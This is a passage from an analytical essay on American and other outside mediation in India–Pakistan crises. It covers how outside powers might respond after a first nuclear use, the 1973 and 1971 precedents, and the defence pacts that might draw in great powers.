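If mediation cut the danger to 2 per cent per crisis, it would take a rise from four crises to about ten to cancel the benefit. If it cut the danger only to 4 per cent, one extra crisis would cancel the benefit. These numbers are also invented, and they ignore the possibility that overconfident governments fight harder in each crisis. But the comparison shows that the disagreement is about how much a mediator reduces the danger in each crisis and how many extra crises its presence causes.

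When Pakistan seized territory in 1999, Clinton refused to rescue it, and Pakistan has not tried to seize territory in that way again. This suggests that mediation need not encourage aggression if the mediator makes the aggressor give up what it took. Militant attacks have continued, however, and Sood concludes that outside intervention defused crises but did not deter new ones.

Besides moral hazard, Pakistan's nuclear posture may explain those attacks. Narang thinks the posture let Pakistan pursue its aims in India more aggressively after 1998 and led to more frequent and intense crises. The Belfer Center's *Pakistan's Nuclear Posture*, a summary of his argument, concluded that Pakistan's threat of first use had seemingly deterred Indian conventional retaliation, which left militant groups free to attack Indian cities. On this view, Pakistan would take risks even without a mediator. India's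 attacks in 2016, 2019 and 2025 have since weakened the claim that the posture deters retaliation.

Those attacks also suggest that the moral hazard now affects India at least as much as Pakistan. Yusuf and Zeb argue that American acceptance of the 2016 raid would have encouraged India to think it could strike and rely on Washington to hold Pakistan back. Bolton's support in 2019 and Trump's indifference in April 2025 would have given India similar encouragement. But Modi also had strong domestic reasons to strike. Yusuf and Zeb call domestic politics the overriding influence on India in 2019, so American encouragement probably permitted the strikes more than it caused them.

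### From broker towards partisan

Yusuf and Zeb believe that since 2016 the United States has at times acted more like India's partner than an honest broker. The timing of its main interventions supports part of this view.

| Crisis | Main American intervention | Time since the event that set off the crisis | Attacks between the two countries by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Clinton meets Sharif, 4 July | About six weeks after India's first air attacks | Fighting on India's side of the Line of Control |
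| 2001–02, first phase | Powell visits, 16 January | 34 days | Artillery fire only |
| 2001–02, second phase | Armitage visits, early June | About three weeks | Artillery fire only |
| 2008 | Rice and Mullen visit, by 3 December | 7 days | None |
| 2016 | None needed | – | One raid, which Pakistan denied |
| 2019 | Pompeo's and Bolton's calls, 27–28 February | About 13 days | Air raids by both |
| 2025 | Vance's and Rubio's calls, 9–10 May | 17–18 days | Missile and drone attacks by both |

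In 2001–02 and 2008, senior American officials arrived while there was still a chance of preventing an Indian attack. In 2019 and 2025, 12 and 15 days passed between the militants' attack and India's first strike, but American officials began serious mediation only after both countries had used force. A mediator who waits for alarming intelligence has to stop a war that has already begun, when the public in both countries is angrier.

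This timing favoured India, which wanted to strike first and then stop, but it does not prove that American officials intended to favour India. In 2025 the administration seems mostly to have wanted to stay out. The United States also needed Pakistan less after American forces left Afghanistan in 2021, so it no longer had the reason that had made it so attentive in 2001 and 2008. Once the danger looked serious, the administration returned to seeking a ceasefire from both sides, as Yusuf's theory predicts.

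Sood agrees with much of this from the Indian side. He writes that governments have increasingly accepted India's right to self-defence, which he counts as a gain. He and Yusuf differ on whether the change is fair, but because they broadly agree that it happened, their accounts are more convincing together than either would be alone.

China's behaviour is a problem for the theories too. China helped calm the crises of 1999, 2002 and 2008, but Sood cites early assessments that it gave Pakistan critical real-time information for early warning and targeting during the fighting of May 2025. It has also become Pakistan's largest arms supplier. If Pakistan can count on this help, the United States is no longer what Knopf calls "the only game in town", and Crawford would expect American warnings to carry less weight. Yusuf's expectation that strong powers will support American mediation would also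 need qualifying, since a state can call for restraint while supplying one side with information.

### American standing in 2026

If anything, Trump has become less partial to India since the ceasefire. Pakistan's government nominated him for the Nobel Peace Prize in June 2025, the same week he gave Munir lunch at the White House. That August the United States raised tariffs on Indian goods to 50 per cent, partly because India was buying Russian oil. During 2026 he kept citing Sharif's praise, while India kept denying that he had mediated.

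Pakistan therefore has more reason than it had in early 2025 to expect Washington to listen. In February 2026, Yusuf and Zeb were still unsure whether the ceasefire had restored Pakistan's faith in American mediation or the slow American start had damaged it. Sharif's praise suggests the ceasefire restored it, but flattering an American president takes little effort and is weak evidence of what Pakistan's army would do under attack.

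India's position is more difficult. Its leaders answered American calls in 2025 and could do so again, since a reliable message is useful even from someone they dislike. But Trump has told the Indian public dozens of times that he forced their government to stop. An Indian prime minister who took a similar call in the next crisis would have to expect Washington to claim victory publicly within hours, and opponents at home would use that against him. He might then delay taking the call until Indian forces had done more damage. Rice and Armitage could pass on promises without this problem, partly because they let the two governments describe the result in their own words.

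## What outside powers could do after a first nuclear use

American officials have helped to end crises between India and Pakistan with visits, telephone calls and carried messages, always before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. Michael Krepon (2015), in *The Next War or the Last War in South Asia?*, doubted that these methods would survive an explosion. Krepon, a co-founder of the Stimson Center, imagined a large bombing in India that investigators trace to a Pakistani group. Both armies prepare for a limited war. Pakistan moves missiles about openly, partly to bring Washington in, and sends Nasr launchers towards the front. India attacks, and then a mushroom cloud appears over Pakistani soil. It might be an accident, or an Indian air strike might have hit a Nasr battery. (A bomb should not set off a well-designed nuclear warhead, but outsiders do not know how well Pakistan designed its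 own.)

Krepon wrote that the American crisis playbook no longer applies after a first nuclear use, because it assumes that India would rather not fight. The secretary of state cannot fly into a radioactive war zone, airlines stay away, and embassies hurry to evacuate their citizens. He said that war games that start like this typically end badly.

The loss of visits matters less than it seemed to in 2015, since American officials arranged the ceasefire of May 2025 entirely by telephone. But the visits of 2002 also helped discourage an attack. An evacuation would have the opposite effect, because Indian or Pakistani officers might take it as a sign that Washington expected more explosions.

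### What would be left to use

The times in the table are rough estimates, partly drawn from past crises.

| Lever | Who holds it | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Telling each side what the other is preparing | The United States; China with Pakistan | Minutes to a few hours |
| Carrying offers | Any government both capitals will answer, such as the United States or Saudi Arabia | Minutes to send, perhaps a day to settle |
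| Threatening whoever fires next | The United States, preferably with China | Minutes to make, a day or more to carry out |
| Promising India aid, arms or protection | Mainly the United States | Hours to promise, days to deliver |
| Cutting money and supplies | The United States, China, Russia, the Gulf states | Weeks |
| A joint demand to stop | The United States and China, or the UN Security Council | Hours to days |
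| Help with casualties | Many governments and the Red Cross | One to three days |

Information is the most useful of these in the first hours. American satellites carry sensors that detect nuclear explosions, so Washington could tell both governments within minutes where the weapon exploded and roughly how large it was. The Washington Examiner's *How the US military guards against India-Pakistan nuclear war* listed detecting nuclear preparations among the main American priorities in May 2025. In 2019 American officials could reassure both sides because neither was preparing a nuclear attack. After an explosion, Pakistan would probably be readying more weapons, and Washington would have to decide whether to say so.

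The effect of an American report that Pakistan is not preparing an attack would depend heavily on whether India trusted it. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that India puts the chance of a full Pakistani attack at 40 per cent. American analysts will correctly report no preparations 95 per cent of the time when there are none, but will miss real preparations 30 per cent of the time, because mobile launchers are hard to find. A report of no preparations should then lower India's estimate to about 17 per cent. But if India suspects that Washington would give the same report 60 per cent of the time even when an attack was coming, its estimate falls only to about 30 per cent. Under the rule for two distrustful governments, an India that could destroy 81 per cent of Pakistan's weapons would be safer waiting if its estimate were below 19 per cent. It would therefore wait if it fully trusted the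 Americans and might strike if it did not. Washington would also have to describe what it saw without giving locations, since the same pictures could help India find launchers.

A ceasefire offer needs terms that India's prime minister could accept. Indian troops might halt where they are while Pakistan stops firing and pulls back its Nasr launchers, with the United States verifying both. In the conventional war that Ilhan Niaz imagines in Dawn, Saudi, Russian and American leaders telephone the two capitals. Pakistan welcomes a ceasefire, and India refuses because it remembers how Trump treated it in 2025. Niaz is a Pakistani writing for Pakistanis, but it is hard to see why India would be more willing to accept a ceasefire after a nuclear attack.

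A threat to punish the next country to use a nuclear weapon would most likely apply to India, which would see itself facing punishment for answering an attack while the attacker went free. It would make more sense for Washington to tell Pakistan that using a second weapon would bring the United States in on India's side, and to tell India that it could count on American support only if it held back. This resembles Crawford's pivotal deterrence, but it would also bring American forces closer to fighting.

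A promise to the attacked country has helped prevent retaliation at least once. When Iraq fired about 40 missiles at Israel in early 1991, the United States sent Patriot air-defence batteries and asked Israel not to retaliate, and it didn't. But those missiles carried conventional warheads and killed few people. After a nuclear attack, India would want more than air-defence batteries. It would also put little trust in a hasty American pledge of nuclear protection, because it built its own bomb partly to avoid relying on such pledges.

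Cutting off money would take too long. The loan threat of 1999 took weeks, and both armies would fight the first three days with what they already had. Investors, insurers and airlines would also leave within hours without being asked, so foreign governments could hardly threaten India with that loss, though they could offer to help reverse it.

A joint demand from Washington and Beijing would give both sides a clear point at which to stop, and India could say it was deferring to the world and not to Pakistan. The response to the 1998 nuclear tests suggests that such a demand could be slow to come. India tested on 11 May, and three days later the Security Council criticised it in a statement that India rejected as unacceptable, according to the Indian Embassy. The United Nations (1998) reported that the five permanent members' foreign ministers agreed a joint text on 4 June and that the Council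 endorsed it unanimously on 6 June, nine days after Pakistan's first tests. They would presumably move faster after an attack, but China would have to be willing to press Pakistan in public, and Russia would have to let the Council press India.

Medical help would do little to stop the war, since foreign teams would mostly wait for a ceasefire before going in. It could not do much for a bombed city either. Toon and colleagues estimate that one weapon detonated over Pakistan's most crowded district would injure 300,000 people, and the United States has only about 2,000 beds in burn units.

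### From hour 0 to hour 72

Suppose one small nuclear weapon explodes over an Indian military column inside Pakistan, producing the cloud Krepon describes. It is noon on a summer day in New Delhi and 2:30 a.m. in Washington, and India's government can still communicate by telephone.

| Hours | What outsiders could be doing | What India has to decide | Can outsiders act first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | Confirming the explosion; waking the president | Whether to fire back at once, ready its nuclear weapons, and keep bombing near Nasr launchers | No |
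| 1–3 | Making the first calls and saying what the satellites show | Whether to believe them | Barely |
| 3–8 | Carrying the first offers; American and Chinese leaders talk | Whether the ground advance resumes | Yes, by telephone |
| 8–24 | Drafting a joint demand; the Security Council meets | Whether to retaliate with nuclear weapons, and how heavily | Yes, if India has waited |
| 24–48 | Promising India support; threatening Pakistan; evacuating citizens | How long it can wait, or how to meet Pakistan's answer if it has fired | Yes |
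| 48–72 | Moving medical teams nearby; offering talks in a third country | Which terms to accept | Yes |

India will have to make its most urgent choices before anyone abroad can say anything useful. If its aircraft keep hunting launchers in the first hour, Pakistani officers may fire more of them. If India starts readying its own missiles, Pakistan may see that too. The decision on the ground advance comes next, because Kanwal estimates that fresh troops could move forward again in six to eight hours.

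India can take longer to decide whether to retaliate, since a strike on a tank column leaves its nuclear weapons intact. The pressure to hurry would be political. George Perkovich, writing for the Carnegie Endowment in 2016, expected that Indian leaders would feel pushed to respond with nuclear weapons after a Pakistani nuclear attack, and that American diplomacy might restrain them only for a time. In Toon and colleagues' scenario, 60 weapons have exploded by hour 72, and outsiders have had about one day to prevent most of them.

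Governments could save some of those hours by preparing early. American and Chinese officials could agree on the wording of a joint demand, and Washington could settle with India and Pakistan who would take a call in the first hour and how they would verify it. In *Terrorism and Indo-Pakistani Escalation*, a memorandum for the Council on Foreign Relations, Markey urged Washington to build up its ability to limit escalation before a crisis. He thought a terrorist attack was unlikely to lead to a nuclear exchange, but the same preparations would help if one did.

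### What Kissinger could make Israel do in 1973

Outside powers have sometimes forced a partner to stop fighting while it was winning. In October 1973, Israel was driving back the Egyptian and Syrian armies that had attacked it when the American secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, flew to Moscow. He settled the framework of a ceasefire there in four hours, according to the Nixon Foundation (2014). The Security Council adopted it, and the fighting was due to end on the evening of 22 October.

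The fighting did not end, partly because of Kissinger. A four-hour communications breakdown had delayed news of the ceasefire to Israel, as Dawn reported from declassified papers, and he let the Israelis know that Washington would understand if they took slightly longer to stop. He told Prime Minister Golda Meir that there would be no "violent protests from Washington" if something happened overnight, according to JTA, a Jewish news agency. William Burr calls this a "virtual green light" in *The October War and U.S. Policy* (2003). Israeli forces then surrounded Egypt's Third Army, about 20,000 men, on the east bank of the Suez Canal.

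On 24 October the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, sent a letter suggesting that Moscow might act alone, and the United States raised the alert level of its forces, including nuclear forces. Kissinger now had to reverse what he had allowed. The Israel State Archives' *We Must Understand That the Russians Will Not Permit Us to Destroy* documents the pressure on Israel through 26 October. That morning the Israeli cabinet agreed to let through only blood plasma for the wounded. By evening Kissinger was demanding food and water for the whole army and warning Israel that it would bring on itself "a confrontation with the Soviets" and make it hard for Washington to stand by it. One of his aides accused Israel of having started that day's fighting. Kissinger later accepted that it had not, but pressed harder anyway. Meanwhile the Israeli air force was bombing on a much larger scale than the defence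 minister had approved.

Israel let the first convoy through on 28 October, six days after the ceasefire deadline. Under Kissinger's formula, which he explained to colleagues in the *Minutes of WSAG Meeting*, the two sides would argue about the ceasefire line while non-military supplies went in under UN supervision. Israel also got the direct talks it wanted between Israeli and Egyptian officers.

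India could end up where Israel was in 1973, about to inflict a defeat that a third power would not accept. Saving Pakistan's army would remove its generals' best reason to use nuclear weapons again, much as saving Egypt's Third Army kept Egypt willing to talk. Meir's government also had its own reasons to spare the Egyptians, and it could blame the Americans for an unpopular choice. An Indian prime minister who wanted to hold back might welcome the same excuse, though a Security Council demand would be a better one than a call from Trump.

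The precedent fits badly in other ways. Israel was fighting with weapons that American aircraft were delivering during the war, whereas India makes many of its own and buys the rest from several countries. Israel could also concede gradually, one truckload of supplies at a time, starting with plasma, while a decision about nuclear retaliation has fewer small steps. Nobody had used a nuclear weapon on Israeli troops. Kissinger needed about four days to change the Israelis' minds after their army had completed the encirclement, in a war where the two superpowers were already talking constantly.

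### UN promises that leave out India and Pakistan

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 255* (1968) welcomed the intention of certain states to assist victims of nuclear aggression or the threat of it, but only if the victims were members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) without nuclear weapons. The NPT recognises five nuclear-weapon states, the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, and its other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. The Council adopted the resolution by ten votes to none, with five abstentions, including those of India and Pakistan.

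Under the UN Security Council's *Security assurances* (1995), usually known as Resolution 984, any state may bring a nuclear attack to the Council at once, and the five nuclear-weapon states will seek Council action to help the victim. Members may offer medical, technical and humanitarian aid if the victim asks, and the Council intends to recommend procedures for making the aggressor pay compensation. The resolution doesn't oblige any state to fight, and any of the five can veto Council action.

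India and Pakistan have never joined the NPT, so these assurances do not cover them. In 1998 the UN Security Council repeated that the two countries "cannot have the status" of nuclear-weapon states under the treaty, which reserves it for countries that tested before 1967. Bangladesh, Nepal and Sri Lanka are covered, but the promises concern acts of aggression, and fallout that drifted over a border would probably not count as aggression.

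Despite the gap in the law, the Security Council may act on any threat to peace and would certainly meet. The bigger problem is that no one has promised India that they would punish Pakistan or pay for the damage, so a prime minister deciding whether to hold back would have no such commitment to point to.

### Stopping the war without rewarding the first user

American officials have thought a good deal about limited nuclear attacks, but mostly about attacks on the United States and its allies. *Project Atom 2024* (2024), from the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes the head of US Strategic Command telling Congress that "We must be ready if deterrence fails". Garlauskas, Park and Imai (2026) focus mainly on North Korea in *Preparing for and countering limited nuclear attacks in East Asia*. They argue that being ready to keep fighting despite a limited nuclear attack helps to deter one. They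 also think that a nuclear-armed enemy losing a war with the United States is more likely to make such an attack than to accept defeat. If that holds for Pakistan, outside powers that encouraged India to keep fighting after a first nuclear use would make a second more likely.

The closest case is Ukraine, a country without an American defence treaty facing a nuclear-armed invader. In *How to deter Russian nuclear use in Ukraine*, Matthew Kroenig advised the US president to make public but deliberately vague threats beforehand and to be ready to strike Russian forces with conventional weapons if Russia used a nuclear weapon. CNAS (2022), a Washington think tank, warned that Russian nuclear use would make a direct war between NATO and Russia much more likely. If Pakistan used a nuclear weapon against Indian troops on its soil, the attacker would not be an American adversary, and India could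 retaliate by itself. Pakistan could also say, with some truth, that it had used the weapon against an invasion.

If outside powers press for an immediate ceasefire, Pakistan will have stopped an army with one nuclear weapon, and other governments will notice that it worked. If they leave India to punish Pakistan, the punishment may be massive. Suppose, again using invented probabilities, that pressing for a ceasefire cuts the chance of a war on cities from 40 to 20 per cent. If such a war would kill 27 million people, pressing for a ceasefire saves an expected 5.4 million lives. The precedent would have to raise the chance of an equally deadly later war by 20 percentage points to cancel out that saving. This seems to favour pressing for a ceasefire. An Indian government would judge it differently, because India would be the most likely target next time.

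Outside governments could try to arrange a ceasefire first and punish Pakistan afterward. India would withdraw, as it had planned to do after a shallow attack, and they would then isolate Pakistan, cut its loans, and demand compensation and the removal of whoever gave the order. But Pakistan's generals would have less reason to agree to a ceasefire if they expected to lose their posts and perhaps their freedom afterward, and India might refuse one if the penalties were light enough for the generals to accept. I know of no proposal that avoids this problem, and the terms would probably depend on which government more urgently wanted the war to end.

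### Taking Pakistan's weapons away

Some Americans have proposed a more drastic step: sending troops to seize Pakistan's warheads. In October 2001 the Carnegie Endowment published a call for plans to find and regain any nuclear material that Pakistan lost, and to remove it from the country only as a last option. Fox News' *U.S. has plan to secure Pakistan nukes if country falls to Taliban* later quoted an intelligence source saying that such plans existed, and reported that special forces had trained for the task in Nevada. Hot Air's *The ally from hell* (2011) reprinted part of a magazine article saying that American units in the region could deal with a single missing weapon in a small raid. Ploughshares' *Talk of U.S. plans to secure Pakistani nuclear weapons 'wildly hypothetical'* noted that a senior US defence official had dismissed some of the talk as "wildly hypothetical and speculative".

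These plans were made in case of theft, a coup or the collapse of the state. In a war with India, Pakistan's army would still control the weapons and would fight to keep them. Pervez Musharraf said that a raid would bring "total confrontation by the whole nation", according to NDTV's *US has snatch and grab plan for Pakistan's nuclear weapons*.

A raid would also have to succeed at nearly every site at once. Clary (2010), in *Thinking about Pakistan's Nuclear Security in Peacetime, Crisis and War*, judged that Pakistan kept its warheads at between a few and a dozen or so sites in peacetime. The journalist Jeffrey Goldberg told WKAR (2011), an American radio station, that there were perhaps 12 to 15. If American troops had an independent 90 per cent chance of success at each of 15 sites, they would succeed at all of them about 21 per cent of the time. After a first explosion, crews would have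 moved many warheads into the field. With 50 locations, the chance falls to about 0.5 per cent, even if the Americans knew where all of them were.

Lewis (2010), in *Managing the Danger from Pakistan's Nuclear Stockpile*, considered the arsenal largely secure in peacetime and saw greater danger when it was put on alert in a crisis. An American attempt to seize the weapons would add to that danger. Pakistani officers who saw helicopters approaching a storage site could not tell whether the Americans were acting alone or clearing the way for India, and either way they would be about to lose their weapons. Krepon thought that carrying out such plans would result in "multiple mushroom clouds" and that even talking about them was a bad idea. Feroz Khan, a former officer of Pakistan's Strategic Plans Division, quotes him with approval in *Nuclear Security in Pakistan* and adds that such talk makes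 Pakistan warier of American help. Pakistan accepted American training in nuclear security after 2001 but refused equipment that might reveal its secrets.

Goldberg reported that after American commandos killed Osama bin Laden at Abbottabad in May 2011, Pakistani officials feared an American raid as much as they feared jihadists. In the hours after a nuclear explosion, even putting an American special forces unit on alert in the Gulf could revive that fear. Washington would do better to keep those units where they were and tell Asim Munir so in the first call. It could still offer to help recover a lost warhead after a ceasefire if Pakistan asked.

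## When the United States, Russia or China might join the fighting

An American raid on Pakistan's warheads would bring the United States into the war overnight. Most other ways of joining are more gradual, and the three powers have already taken some steps short of fighting. They have armed India and Pakistan, passed them intelligence and once sent warships, but none has ever fought in a war between the two countries.

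### Grades of involvement

| Grade | What the outside power does | Closest example |
|---|---|---|
| Diplomacy | Carries messages, votes at the UN, offers or withholds aid | United States, in most crises since 1999 |
| Arms and intelligence | Supplies weapons, or tells one side where the other's forces are | China, May 2025 |
| Nuclear alert | Makes its own nuclear forces readier to fire | United States, October 1973, over the Middle East |
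| Forces in the area | Moves ships, aircraft or troops to where they could fight | United States and Soviet Union, December 1971 |
| Combat | Fires on Indian or Pakistani forces, or on another outside power | None |
| Nuclear use | Explodes a nuclear weapon of its own | None |

The order is rough, since a government might send ships before it changes its nuclear alert level. Combat also covers two very different events, one great power joining the war and great powers fighting each other. If Chinese troops fired on Indian troops in the Himalayas, a third nuclear state would have joined the war, but it would not be a great-power war unless at least two of the United States, Russia and China fought each other.

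### Entrapment and chain-ganging

Glenn Snyder wrote in 1984 that members of an alliance fear both abandonment by an ally in a crisis and entrapment, which means being dragged into a war over interests they do not share. Guarding against one makes the other more likely, because a firm promise of support reassures a nervous ally but may also make it reckless.

In *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks* (1990), Thomas Christensen and Jack Snyder compared some allied states to convicts shackled together, who all go over the cliff if one of them does. A state follows its ally into war when it thinks that losing the ally would ruin its own security, as Germany followed Austria-Hungary and France followed Russia in 1914. The opposite mistake is buck-passing, in which each state leaves the fighting to someone else, as Britain and France did for much of the 1930s. Christensen and Snyder argued that leaders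 tend to chain themselves to allies when they think attackers have the advantage and a war will be over quickly, and to wait when they expect defence to be strong.

*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) describes South Asia as a chain gang, in which allies drag their patrons into war, and argues that India and Pakistan now have opposing great-power patrons "for the first time", the United States and China respectively. But they also had opposing patrons in the 1971 war, when Moscow backed India while Washington and Beijing backed Pakistan. Nor does the theory of chain gangs suggest that the patrons would join the fighting. Pakistan is useful to China because it ties down much of India's army, but China has its own nuclear weapons and would survive the loss of Pakistan. The United States would also survive a defeat of India. Christensen and Snyder would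 therefore expect both patrons to pass the buck, unless one of them came to think that its standing everywhere depended on this war, as Richard Nixon and Henry Kissinger came close to thinking in 1971.

### What the powers have promised

The nearest thing to an American promise to fight for Pakistan is an agreement of March 1959. It provides for action against aggression, "including the use of armed forces, as may be mutually agreed upon". Washington would have to agree each time, and the agreement refers to a resolution of Congress about attacks by countries under communist control, which India is not. President John Kennedy's government also assured Pakistan in 1962 that it would help against Indian aggression. Kissinger cited this assurance in 1971, but State Department officials denied that the United States had any binding obligation. Pakistan has been a "major non-NATO ally" since 2004,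 which makes arms sales easier but does not commit the United States to defend it.

The United States has agreements with India on logistics (2016), secure communications (2018) and the sharing of maps and satellite data (2020). They allow American ships to refuel in Indian ports and Indian missiles to use American positioning data. None requires the United States to defend India.

Moscow came closer to promising to join a war when the Soviet Union and India signed a 20-year treaty on 9 August 1971 (full text in "The World and Japan" Database, *Treaty of Peace, Friendship and Cooperation*, 1971). Article IX barred each country from helping a third party at war with the other. If either was attacked or threatened, the two had to consult at once and take "appropriate effective measures". The scholarly article *Soviet-Indian Friendship Treaty, 1971-1984* reports that India insisted on adding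 Article IX to the Soviet draft, and that an Indian columnist of the time thought its opening sentence was meant to stop Moscow from placating Pakistan.

Article IX does not guarantee military help, because a measure can be "effective" without being military, though some Indian writers, including a contributor to Mainstream Weekly, treat it as a guarantee. *Soviet Treaty-Making in the Third World*, a declassified CIA memorandum, contrasted the Soviet treaties with India, Egypt and Iraq with those inside the Soviet bloc, which, unlike India's, had "mutual assistance" in their titles.

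Russia and India replaced their Soviet-era treaty in January 1993 with a looser one on friendship and cooperation. The new treaty contains no promise of armed help and drops the language about third parties at war. TASS's *Russian-Indian 30-year-old friendship treaty plays important role* interviewed the Indian analyst Nandan Unnikrishnan for the treaty's thirtieth anniversary, and he thinks it still matters a great deal. TV BRICS's *Russia and India celebrate the 30th anniversary of the Treaty of Friendship* quotes him as saying it means that neither side will harm the other's strategic interests.

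China's treaty with Pakistan is similar. It entered into force on 4 January 2006, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry. C3S's *China* (2006), an Indian commentary, says its main effect is to bar each country from joining alliances that infringe the other's sovereignty, security or territorial integrity. Chinese officials often call the friendship "iron-clad", but The Express Tribune's *Building a shared future*, an article for the 75th anniversary of relations in 2026, describes China as supporting "Pakistan's efforts" to safeguard its independence and territory.

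The defence pacts with the strongest language do not include the United States, Russia or China. In September 2025 Pakistan and Saudi Arabia agreed to treat any attack on either as an "act of aggression against both", according to The Pioneer's *Pakistan, Saudi and Turkiye sign joint defence agreement* (2026). When asked whether the pact put Saudi Arabia under Pakistan's nuclear protection, a senior Saudi official said it covered "all military means", according to Middle East Eye's *Saudi Arabia and Pakistan sign mutual defence pact*.

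On 7 August 2026 Turkey joined Saudi Arabia and Pakistan in the Mecca Joint Defence Agreement. Under Article 2, an armed attack from outside on one party "shall be considered an attack against all the 'Parties'" (Business Standard, *Mutual defence, intel sharing part of the Mecca defence pact*, 2026). The parties must help at once, but they decide the scope and nature of that help after an objective assessment of what the victim needs, according to the Turkish text in Dalkılıç's *Mekke Anlaşması'nın tam metni* (2026). The Turkish government told its parliament that the clause would not operate automatically and that sending troops would require a separate vote (Hürriyet Daily News, *Parliament approves defense pact with Saudi Arabia and Pakistan*). Turkey finished ratifying the agreement on 27 November (Al-Monitor, *Erdogan completes Turkey's ratification of Mecca defence pact*, 2026).

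| Agreement | What it requires if war comes | Duty to fight |
|---|---|---|
| US–Pakistan, 1959 | Action that both governments agree on, against communist aggression | No |
| US–India, 2016–2020 | Nothing; covers supplies, communications and data | No |
| Soviet Union–India, 1971 (ended) | No help to the enemy; consultation and "effective measures" | No |
| Russia–India, 1993 | Consultation, and no harm to the other's security | No |
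| China–Pakistan, 2005 | No alliances against the other | No |
| Saudi Arabia–Pakistan, 2025 | Treating an attack on one as an attack on both | Implied |
| Mecca agreement, 2026 | Immediate help, whose form each government decides | To help, not necessarily to fight |

The Mecca agreement has already had a small test. After the Houthi movement in Yemen attacked Saudi Arabia, the three governments decided on 5 October to deploy forces there. Pakistan's defence minister said that only Saudi troops were in combat while the Turkish and Pakistani armies played "a supportive role" (Hussain, *Pak, Turkiye agree to deploy forces in Saudi*, 2026). Pakistan sent more soldiers on 28 November (The Straits Times, *Pakistan deploys troops in Saudi Arabia, army says*, 2026). Since Pakistan and Turkey interpreted the clause so cautiously against a militia, Saudi Arabia and Turkey seem very unlikely to interpret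 it boldly against a nuclear-armed India.

Article 1 protects "internationally recognised borders", and the Line of Control in Kashmir is not one. Article 2 has no such limit, but India would say that it was answering an attack from Pakistani soil. In Belfer Center's *How Impactful will the Mecca Joint Defense Agreement be Strategically?* (2026), contributors thought the pact was mostly about Israel, Iran and doubts about Washington, and one called it more public relations than practical defence. India said only that it was watching closely, according to Raj's *Saudi, Pak, Turkey forge Mecca Pact* (2026).

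Turkey's NATO membership creates a possible but weak link to the United States. NATO's defence clause covers attacks on members' territory in Europe, North America and Turkey, and on their forces in the Mediterranean and the North Atlantic. It would not cover an attack on a Turkish ship in Karachi, such as the one visiting in the first week of May 2025.

### The war of 1971

In 1971, too, no treaty obliged any great power to fight, but the United States and the Soviet Union still sent warships. The war began in East Pakistan, now Bangladesh, where Pakistan's army started killing supporters of autonomy in March. About ten million refugees fled to India. Nixon and Kissinger, then his national security adviser, avoided criticising Pakistan's president, Yahya Khan, partly because he was their secret channel to China. Kissinger flew from Pakistan to Beijing in July, then told India's ambassador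 that India could not expect American help if China intervened in a war between India and Pakistan.

India signed its treaty with Moscow three weeks later. The Tribune, an Indian newspaper, argues that India needed a Soviet assurance because the United States was encouraging China to act if India attacked. Indian troops were fighting inside East Pakistan by late November. Open war began on 3 December, when Pakistan bombed Indian airfields. The Soviet Union vetoed ceasefire resolutions in the Security Council while the Indian army closed in on Dacca, the eastern capital.

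The CIA then relayed a report from a source in Delhi that Indira Gandhi, India's prime minister, meant to turn west after winning in the east, take the Pakistani part of Kashmir and destroy Pakistan's armour and air force. The report led Nixon and Kissinger to conclude that India, with Soviet backing, was about to break up Pakistan, an American partner, while China watched. Historians still argue over whether Gandhi had any such plan, and many American officials doubted it at the time.

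On 10 December Nixon ordered about ten ships, led by the nuclear-powered aircraft carrier USS *Enterprise*, to the Bay of Bengal. The official purpose was to evacuate Americans from Dacca. Kissinger later described the deployment as a warning against an attack on West Pakistan and as a way to have forces nearby if Moscow pressured China.

That same evening Kissinger met Huang Hua, China's ambassador to the UN, in New York. American records since published by the State Department show that he described the ships' movements and the arms that other countries were sending to Pakistan. He also told Huang that if China acted to protect its security, the United States would oppose anyone who interfered, which was an invitation to move troops towards India.

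On 12 December Huang asked for an urgent meeting, and Nixon and Kissinger assumed that China had decided to act against India. They thought Soviet forces might then attack China to protect India, and the United States would have to support Beijing or see its new China policy collapse. Nixon asked whether that meant using nuclear weapons. Kissinger did not say yes, but the two agreed to tell Beijing that the United States would not stand aside if the Soviet Union attacked. But at the meeting, Huang told Kissinger's deputy, Alexander Haig, that China would accept a ceasefire at the UN.

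China had good reasons to stay out. Snow had closed most of the Himalayan passes, which was one reason India had waited until December. China's army was in turmoil after the death of its head, Lin Biao, in September. About forty Soviet divisions stood near the Chinese border, and according to American intelligence reports that leaked at the time, the Soviet ambassador in Delhi had promised a diversionary attack in Xinjiang if China intervened.

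The ambassador had also said that the Soviet fleet would not let the Americans intervene. Moscow sent two groups of ships from Vladivostok, including cruisers and submarines with anti-ship missiles. Their commander, Vladimir Kruglyakov, claimed years later that he had surfaced his submarines so that the Americans would see them. Most of his ships seem to have arrived only after the fighting in the east had ended, so they probably did not stop the *Enterprise* from doing anything.

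The American carrier *Enterprise* entered the Bay of Bengal on 15 December 1971 and kept well away from the battle. Pakistan's army in the east surrendered the next day. India offered a ceasefire in the west, and Pakistan accepted it on 17 December. By then Soviet officials had passed on India's assurance that it did not want West Pakistani territory. Nixon and Kissinger believed their pressure had saved West Pakistan, and it may have made Moscow more eager for India to stop. But India's quick victory in the east and its limited aims would explain why the war ended even if the carrier had not been sent.

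The danger was real even though no American ship came close to fighting, because the White House had misjudged both India and China within a few days. It had prepared to confront the Soviet Union over a Chinese attack on India that nobody in Beijing had ordered. That confrontation would have required China to attack India, the Soviet Union to attack China and the United States to respond, and Chinese leaders refused to take the first step.

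### Chinese support for Pakistan in May 2025

China was much more useful to Pakistan by 2025 than it had been in 1971. SIPRI estimates that China supplied 81 per cent of Pakistan's arms imports between 2020 and 2024. In May 2025 Pakistan flew Chinese J-10C fighters armed with long-range PL-15 missiles and defended its cities and bases with Chinese radars and air-defence missiles. American officials told Reuters that a J-10 had shot down at least two Indian aircraft. India later admitted losing aircraft but did not say how many. The remains of at least one PL-15 landed in Indian fields.

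The evidence that China gave Pakistan live intelligence is weaker. The fullest account came from Lieutenant General Rahul Singh, a deputy chief of India's army, in July 2025. He said that while the two countries' directors general of military operations were talking, the Pakistani side said a particular Indian weapon was primed and asked India to pull it back. He concluded that Pakistan was receiving "live inputs" from China. An Indian defence research centre had already said that China helped Pakistan rearrange its radars and adjusted satellite coverage in the two weeks before the fighting.

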